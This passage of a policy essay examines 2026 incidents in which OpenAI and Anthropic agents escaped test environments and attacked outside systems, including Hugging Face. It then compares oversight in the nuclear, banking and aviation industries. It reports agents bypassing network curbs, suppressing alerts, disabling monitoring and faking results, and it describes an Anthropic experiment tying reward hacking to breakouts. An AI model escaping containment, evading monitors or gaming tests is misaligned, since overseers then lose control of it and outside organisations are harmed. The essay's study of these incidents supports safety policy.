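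By the end of August, Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR but had not announced any outside check of its changes. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

### Repairing a fault and questioning an assumption

In the 1970s, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep their goals and assumptions, whereas in double-loop learning they question those too. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below a set temperature. Double-loop learning would require somebody to ask whether the temperature was set correctly.

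OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was single-loop learning. Staff closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests, apparently assuming that the environment was safe once they had repaired its known faults. The agents found another unknown flaw within days.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave up that assumption. In its report, it advises companies never to trust any single control completely and to expect models to find unknown flaws. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about relying on configuration alone. Both companies therefore did some double-loop learning about containment.

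Anthropic suspected that the models had behaved this way because training tasks that reward cheating teach a model to do harmful things for a high score. To test this, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations partly based on OpenAI's accident, the new model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

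The experiment shows how one company can use another's detailed, published account of a failure to test an explanation for it. A short apology wouldn't have given enough information to do this. The experiment doesn't prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause.

Questioning production pressure is more uncomfortable. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false positives. Anthropic is now making these warnings harder to dismiss. OpenAI had a similar weakness in June, when its monitoring raised an alert but the people who checked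 it let the test continue.

OpenAI has explained less about the speed of its own work. Its report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Repairing the particular faults and carrying on makes sense if that is right. But the report also describes weeks of earlier trouble, and executives had reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring.

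Neither company has stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities with safeguards off. There is a good argument for such tests, because a developer can't design protection against abilities it doesn't know its model has. But a company that accepts this argument can still ask whether it needs to run so many tests at once, and whether a product launch should ever set their deadline.

### Do the pauses show learning?

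OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in a broader category of training, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A third pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said within days that it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's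 agents had probed US government websites.

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

An optimist could see these decisions as evidence that OpenAI had learned from its earlier ones. In April 2025 it launched an update despite its testers' unease, and in June 2026 its staff let a test continue after an alert. In September 2026 it stopped a training run over an agent that had done far less damage than the Hugging Face attackers, and then gave up a launch. If the company had learned nothing, it would probably have repaired the network filter and restarted the run.

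The escapes continued, which gives some reason for pessimism. The September incident happened after OpenAI had published its plan to prevent further escapes. According to the Associated Press, the company announced in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. It also dismissed three safety researchers that month, which may have made other staff less willing to report what they see.

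Incident counts don't settle the argument. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed attacks. METR has counted 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's count is lower but covers more companies, so the two lists must differ in what they include or in what their compilers could see.

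As in Edmondson's study of hospital nurses, a high count may mean more failures or a better search for them. After July, OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' past behaviour, and a search of that size is bound to turn up old cases. The number of incidents per test run, grouped by when the incidents happened, would be more informative. If OpenAI had 40 escapes in a million runs before August and 40 in four million afterwards, the rate would have fallen by three-quarters even though the count stayed the same.

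The state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The alleged access is evidence of slow detection, because the state lists foreign government databases among the targets that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If these include the Australian sites, the Australian government probably went weeks without a warning. The access came before the July attack, so it is not evidence that the August safeguards failed. The September escape is much better evidence against those safeguards, though OpenAI's quick decision to stop that run counts in its favour.

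Fear of lawsuits and regulators could also explain the pauses. The motive makes little difference to people the next escape might harm, as long as the company stops. It matters more later, because caution that depends on public attention may fade when the attention does. A pause when the public was paying little attention, no investigation was under way and a rival was about to launch would be stronger evidence that the culture had changed.

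### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

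OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, had published technical and independent reports, and would continue to work with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, the investigation began with an internal alert, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Internal messages from 16 to 20 July should show which account is correct.

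Bonta's remark about culture was meant to explain the attack, but the state could win without proving it. The state alleges that OpenAI used unfair or deceptive business practices and created a public nuisance. It wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change how it works, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the order and the profits would matter far more.

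The suit could reveal information that OpenAI has not published, such as why staff let the June test continue. But Bonta also relies on the company's admissions, including its October report about agents that could switch off monitoring. Suleyman's plan depends on companies volunteering their failures, which they are less likely to do if each admission can become evidence against them.

### What an accident board could add

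Aviation eases this conflict by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US government agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. Federal law prohibits using the board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident. Victims can still sue, but they have to rely on other evidence.

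The NTSB asks the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to supply experts, because they know the aircraft best. These experts help to collect the facts under the direction of the board's investigators, but they don't help to write the analysis or decide the probable cause. RAND, a research organisation, warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that this arrangement still creates conflicts of interest, since a manufacturer's engineers may be gathering evidence that could cost their employer a lot of money.

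After an investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board recommends changes and keeps a public record of whether the recipients have made them. The FAA has to reply to each recommendation within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses. AI companies' published accounts of their own failures lack this kind of follow-up.

The NTSB can also question assumptions that a company would prefer not to examine. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, foreign authorities led the investigations and the NTSB assisted them. In September 2019, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly when an automatic system wrongly pushed the nose down, without properly considering how several alarms at once would affect them. Boeing could have repaired the faulty software without re-examining that assumption, but the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers re-examine similar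 assumptions in other aircraft too.

According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to track incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Rerunning the models would give them an advantage over air crash investigators, who can't repeat a flight with the same aircraft and crew to see what happens.

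The evidence in AI is harder to secure, though. Investigators can guard wreckage at a crash site, but the logs of an AI test sit on the computers of the company under investigation. An AI accident board would need the power to order a company to preserve its records from the first hours, and staff who could read them without the company's help. It would also need a rule for choosing cases, since it couldn't spend a year on each of OpenAI's 80. A sensible first rule might be to investigate any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Under that rule, the board would have investigated both companies' breaches in the summer of 2026, and it could have begun investigating OpenAI in May.

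## What happens when regulators work closely with the companies they oversee?

An accident board starts work after something has gone wrong. A regulator whose staff spend their days at the company might notice the trouble earlier, and Suleyman and Bhaskar want governments to learn about AI by getting roughly this close. But the staff may come to depend on the company's goodwill. American experience in nuclear power, banking and aviation suggests that closeness gives regulators knowledge they often fail to act on. Closeness did the most damage at Boeing, where the company employed the people who checked its work for the regulator.

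### Why closeness brings both insight and deference

In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to a US Senate subcommittee, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School recalled building up a swaps business at Bankers Trust in 1979, when swaps were a new kind of financial contract. About a year later, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised the bank, politely asked whether it could send a team to have swaps explained. Beim spent several hours with the team, which left with an elementary understanding, while his own staff worked on swaps full time.

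A regulator can demand as much data as it likes, but it needs people at the company to explain what the data mean. Beim thinks these people explain more to a regulator who cooperates with them than to one who confronts them. Regulators become deferential partly to keep getting these explanations.

Working closely with companies can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Beim describes a strong form, in which the regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors, and a weak form, in which it doesn't strictly enforce rules they dislike. Capture doesn't require bribery. An official who agrees with colleagues gets on better at work, and one whom the banks like may hope for a better-paid job at one of them.

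### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power, began stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1978. Each plant has at least two, and there were about 150 in 2022, according to the NRC. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has corrected the problems it has recorded. Plant workers can bring safety concerns directly to them. Even *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the industry's lobby group NEI, describes their access to the plant as "unfettered".

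The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a nuclear plant to shut down, but its resident inspectors have less power. They can start enforcement action only with the approval of regional managers, according to a 2026 NRC job notice.

Several rules are meant to keep the inspectors objective. Inspectors must disclose their finances and any earlier ties to people at the plant, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that plant employees attend. It also limits how long they can stay at one site. In 1997 the agency raised this limit from five years to seven, although its staff thought the five-year limit had helped (NRC, 1997).

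In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit on inspectors' postings from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, argued that the old rule forced inspectors to relocate at least every seven years. Seven of the agency's resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, according to the NRC, and an unfilled post is worse than one held by an inspector in his ninth year.

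The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency had issued inconsistent guidance on when it could waive the old limit, and that this could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. NRC staff believe they have enough other safeguards to detect a loss of objectivity. They could test this by comparing how many problems inspectors find in their second year at a site with how many they find in their ninth. This comparison would be imperfect, because an inspector who knows the plant better may find more problems even if he has become more lenient with the company.

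### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water at that spot. The lining wasn't designed to do this, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

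The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the NRC had inspectors at the plant and there were plenty of signs:

- The cooling system was losing water that nobody could account for. The rate rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after the company had repaired a faulty valve. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute.
- Boric acid kept settling on the building's air coolers. They had seldom needed cleaning before, but the company cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
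- The filters on the radiation monitors had lasted about a month, but they now clogged within a week or two, and at times within a day. From 1999 they also collected rust, which a laboratory thought had probably come from a very small steam leak.
- During a shutdown for refuelling in April 2000, plant staff recorded about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits that had leaked onto the edge of the lid.

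The resident inspectors knew about these signs but didn't understand what they meant. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the senior inspector learned of the deposits in 2000, but he remembered them as white crystals and didn't tell his supervisor or investigate further. He had recently reviewed the company's programme for controlling this kind of corrosion and thought well of it, so he expected the company to deal with the problem. A company official said he had shown photographs of the rust to one of the inspectors. The inspector didn't remember seeing them and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant.

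Only a few people at the NRC knew of tests that had indicated leaking boric acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through the reactor's lid in 20 months. Managers at the regional office discussed the leak's symptoms in daily meetings for about three years without asking anyone to investigate. They considered Davis-Besse a good performer and had worse plants to worry about. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new oversight process, under which inspectors reported only problems of more than minor significance. The leak was within the allowed limit, so they stopped mentioning it in their reports.

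The company was no better at examining itself. The task force concluded that Davis-Besse "lacked a self-critical perspective". The plant's own quality auditors had read the paperwork and praised the cleaning of the lid as thorough without looking at the lid.

This was mostly a failure of knowledge and communication rather than capture, although the inspectors trusted the company too easily. The NRC's decision on when to shut the plant is harder to excuse. In August 2001, after cracks appeared at a similar plant, the agency asked operators to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or justify waiting. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling, at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the agency had underestimated the risk of an accident during the delay, and that even its low estimate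 exceeded the risk it normally accepted.

The NRC seems to be forgetting some of the lessons. The task force criticised it for leaving about two and a half years between its inspections of how Davis-Besse corrected its problems. In 2026 the NRC decided to carry out such inspections every three years, with two fewer inspectors. It also changed how it judges whether a finding is "more than minor", and expects to report fewer findings of very low significance. These and other changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

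The agency argues that plants have become safer since 2000, and it may well be right that they need less inspection. But the warning signs at Davis-Besse all looked minor when inspectors considered them separately.

### Examiners inside large banks

Bank supervisors in the United States also station staff at the largest banks. The New York Fed had offices inside Goldman Sachs. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to find out what the organization should change. Beim spent the summer of 2009 working with eight of its senior vice-presidents.

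Beim's report on the New York Fed said that officers deferred to their superiors "similar to an army", the institution deferred to the banks, and many people were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused.

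The report was confidential. It became public only because a commission investigating the crisis demanded documents from the Fed and posted them online.

Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings at the New York Fed, which dismissed her in 2012. She claimed it fired her for doing what Beim had recommended. ProPublica and NPR, which published extracts in 2014, argued that the recordings were evidence that the culture had not changed. According to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014), the New York Fed strongly denied this and said it based personnel decisions only on performance. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

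In some of the recordings, Mike Silva, who led the team of regulators at Goldman, tells colleagues that he will press the bank hard. Beim thought Silva then behaved very timidly. Silva later took a job at GE Capital, and Beim asked how he could not have had such a move in the back of his mind. Beim was guessing at Silva's motives, and Silva did not go to work for Goldman. The recordings are better evidence, but Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. Regulators might also be polite in a meeting and send a stern letter afterward.

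In a 2020 study, economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser measured the effects of bank supervision using records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. Supervisors in each Federal Reserve district give extra attention to its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of large ones. Banks that got extra attention for this reason made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, so they had an interest in the result, but their comparison is clever.

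Distance also seems to matter. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found in 2021 that when regulators closed a field office, the banks it had supervised took on more debt and a higher risk of failure than similar banks nearby. If local supervisors had been thoroughly captured, closing their offices should have made little difference.

But local supervisors may also be more lenient. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, on a schedule set by law. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two groups in 2014 and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. They attributed the difference mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found little support for Beim's suspicion that examiners go easy on banks in the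 hope of a job.

None of these studies isolates the effect of stationing examiners inside banks. Together they suggest that supervising banks more, and from nearby, makes them safer on average, even though nearby supervisors are sometimes too lenient.

### A regulator and airlines that share data

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) takes a more cooperative approach. The FAA and the aviation industry set it up in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80% reduction in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies.

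Working groups study accidents and incidents, list what contributed to them, and estimate how much risk each remedy would remove. The members then agree on which remedies to adopt. For example, they chose warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, and better procedures for landing approaches, to stop crews from flying into the ground by mistake.

Since 2007 a related programme has pooled data from airlines' flight recorders and from voluntary staff reports. MITRE, a non-profit company, holds the data and removes the airlines' names before it shares the results. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment. If twelve airlines each have one alarming approach to the same airport in a year, each may put it down to chance, but the pooled data shows that the airport has a problem.

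No other arrangement described here has a record comparable to CAST's. The FAA credits CAST with helping to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 83% between 1998 and 2008. US passenger airlines then had no major fatal crash from February 2009 until January 2025.

It is unclear how much of this CAST achieved. Flying was getting safer around the world, and Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague have calculated that a passenger's risk of death has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If American risk would have halved anyway, CAST and everything else specific to the United States in those years would account for the fall from 50% of the original level to 17%, which is still a reduction of two-thirds. But the FAA made terrain warning systems compulsory in those years, so even this improvement didn't come from voluntary cooperation alone. Fatal crashes are also so rare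 that one or two can change the figures for a whole decade.

Sharing data also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB later counted 15,214 occasions in records from October 2021 to December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a mile of each other there, including 85 when they were dangerously close. The FAA had the data but closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

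### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' engineers for some of the work of certifying aircraft, because it doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner. Boeing paid these engineers, but the FAA used to appoint them individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, under an arrangement called organization designation authorization, Boeing chose them and they reported to managers in a special unit of the company. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA this way, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

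Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor wrongly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA had eventually delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the results of its inquiry in September 2020. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, although the design assumed a response within four. Boeing did not give this result to the FAA. In several cases, the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a safety problem and didn't tell the agency. Some raised concerns inside Boeing, but those concerns didn't reach the FAA.

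The inquiry also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

FAA specialists objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but FAA managers overruled them after Boeing resisted changing the design. The committee concluded that Boeing had too much influence over its regulator.

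In January 2020, a panel of experts appointed by the transportation secretary found the system of delegation appropriate and effective, and said that the FAA couldn't do all the work alone. The panel and the system's critics could both be right, because the FAA can safely delegate routine checks without delegating the assessment of new software that can take control from the pilots. But the FAA has to understand the software before it can decide whether to delegate its assessment, and Boeing had described this program as less important than it was.

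In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about systems of this kind. The FAA must also approve the people who represent it at a manufacturer, and the manufacturer may not interfere with them or stop them from talking to the agency.

The same law created an expert panel to review the companies that held such authority. Its February 2024 report found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with the FAA's representatives, but the company could still retaliate against them through their pay or their place in the order for layoffs. Some employees also didn't trust the company's reporting channels to protect them.

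In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on paperwork audits. The FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factory and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA has since relaxed some of these controls. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years, let the company resume issuing some safety certificates for individual aircraft, and raised the production limit to 42 a month. That September, it proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations. It alleged, among other violations, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's representatives to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. Congress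 had already banned such interference. The FAA did find out about this case, unlike the simulator test.

### What separated the better arrangements from the worse

The table compares the four arrangements on the features most likely to affect whether a warning leads to action.

| Arrangement | Who employs the insider | Who can stop the work | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The regulator | The NRC, but not the inspector alone | Inspection reports |
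| Bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator, by formal order | Very little, because examination findings are confidential |
| CAST | Each member pays its own staff | Nobody in the team, though the FAA can make rules separately | The agreed remedies, but not the airlines' data |
| Boeing's FAA representatives | Boeing | The representative can refuse approval, and the FAA can ground aircraft | Very little before the crashes |

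Employment by the regulator is probably the most important of these features. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse made a serious mistake, but they had no reason to fear that the company would cut their pay for asking about rust, whereas Boeing's representatives had reason to fear a pay cut for raising concerns. Under the FAA's older system, the company paid the checkers but did not choose them, and they dealt directly with the FAA, though the company still controlled their careers.

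Rotating inspectors solves only part of the problem. It limits friendships and loyalty, but it also removes people who remember earlier conditions. An inspector who arrived at Davis-Besse in 2000 would have found everyone at the plant already used to a leak of 0.2 gallons a minute, while one who had been there in 1996 would have known that the leak had more than tripled. A regulator can reduce this loss of memory by replacing its two inspectors in different years and having each newcomer review several years of old measurements.

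The power to stop work is useful only if the people who hold it learn of the danger. At Davis-Besse, knowledge of the danger was scattered among the NRC's inspectors and specialists, and the officials who could order a shutdown did not have all of it. If a government inspector at an AI company notices that agents in a test have built a secret message board, he needs to be able to reach someone that afternoon who can halt the test. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, much like the advance decisions that Kroll and colleagues favour, but the NRC disagreed.

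Regulators working inside companies also need a way to report concerns without going through their own managers. In 2007 an FAA supervisor allowed Southwest Airlines to keep flying aircraft that had missed compulsory inspections for cracks. Two inspectors in his office had been complaining about his closeness to the airline, and they had to take their evidence to Congress before much changed. Segarra had no such success at the New York Fed. A second office that hears from inspectors directly could help in cases like these. It could also have helped at Davis-Besse, where nobody was suppressing anything, by passing the inspectors' odd observations to a specialist.

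When a regulator publishes its findings, it is harder for it to go easy on a company unnoticed. Outsiders could reconstruct what the NRC's inspectors had seen at Davis-Besse partly because the agency had published its inspection reports. Nobody outside the New York Fed could compare Segarra's claims with its findings on Goldman. But a bank might collapse if its examiners' worries became public at once, and airlines would probably stop sharing flight data if newspapers could name them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep raw data confidential and publish each serious finding after a fixed delay, along with what the regulator asked for and what the company did.

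A regulator's independence can't make up for a lack of competence. The National Academies report *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists five weaknesses of Japan's nuclear regulator before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The regulator was too close to the industry, but it also had too few staff and too little technical skill, was complacent about risk, and was slow to act on credible warnings. After the disaster, nuclear regulators began to write principles for their own safety cultures as well as for those of the companies they inspect.

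Like the research on accidents, these comparisons overrepresent failures, because nobody investigates when an inspector asks about rust early enough to prevent a hole. The banking studies are therefore the best evidence that close supervision does some good overall.

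## What access do governments have inside AI companies?

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to station safety inspectors inside a frontier AI developer, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. British and American officials test models that companies agree to hand over, while the European Union and California can demand information. Testing can reveal that a model is good at hacking, and documents can show that the company knew. But if on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, a government would probably need an official in the building to find out the same afternoon.

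China may come closest to having regulators inside AI companies. In 2015 its Ministry of Public Security announced it would put police offices inside major internet companies, some of which now build large AI models. The offices were meant to deal with fraud and illegal content, so they are a precedent for officials working inside technology companies but not for inspecting AI safety.

| Public body | Can it test a model? | Can it demand information? | What if the company refuses? |
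|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | If the company agrees | No | No legal penalty |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | If the company agrees | No | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State of California | It has no testing programme | Yes, including regular summaries and incident reports | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation of its AI safety law |

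### Models that companies hand over

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. They set out broad aims but set no deadline for giving testers a model.

Companies have sometimes handed models over late or not at all. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of them had not given the institute that access. Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

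Access has since improved. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. But the British institute isn't a regulator, so it can tell a company about a problem but can't delay the launch.

The American body also began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has recently renamed it again, with "Super Intelligence" in the name. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

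CAISI said in its announcement that the agreements covered tests before and after release, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, so testers can see what a criminal who got round them could do. Experts from other agencies can join in, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

The public learns much less than it used to. A month after the announcement, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take the announcement down. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking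 powers*. The White House had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By November the centre had still not resumed publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). Critics fear that officials will tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

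Even a well-run testing programme would miss some dangers if it received models only shortly before release. An official testing a nearly finished model on a government computer could have learned that it was capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but would not have seen the agents' message board in May.

### Information that companies must provide

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them. The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its software interface, or to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

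These powers are much stronger than those of the British and American testers, but officials have to know what to ask for. Developers of the most powerful models must therefore report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty is less useful than it looks because its scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports.

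The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent escapes from a test and reads another company's files but does no lasting damage, the developer could argue that this was not a serious incident.

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

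Both laws mainly cover harm that has already happened, whereas aviation's reporting system collects thousands of near misses. A regulator relying on their definitions could miss the early, seemingly minor events that preceded the Hugging Face attack. It would be better to require a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, even if no one is hurt.

California's SB 53 gives the state some information about what happens before models are released. Normally every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state must keep the details confidential, but from 2027 it will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents.

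A company can still write one set of documents for the state and another to guide its work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of this because it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may have a good-faith reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting its own policy to go further than the law. But the state should check which one the engineers use.

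Two other California measures deal with private auditors and don't put public officials inside companies. The original 2025 version of SB 813 let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and gave developers a reason to seek certification by offering them some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced that year, addressed whether auditors could be trusted by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving the public a way to report their misconduct.

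New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the Illinois measure, SB 315, as a transparency bill that Anthropic supported. Federal legislation could replace large parts of these state laws.

### What Washington might require

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives the government no new access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. AP reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping these promises.

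The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan and others. It grew out of their draft AI bill, which they split into 11 parts for different committees to consider. The act would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

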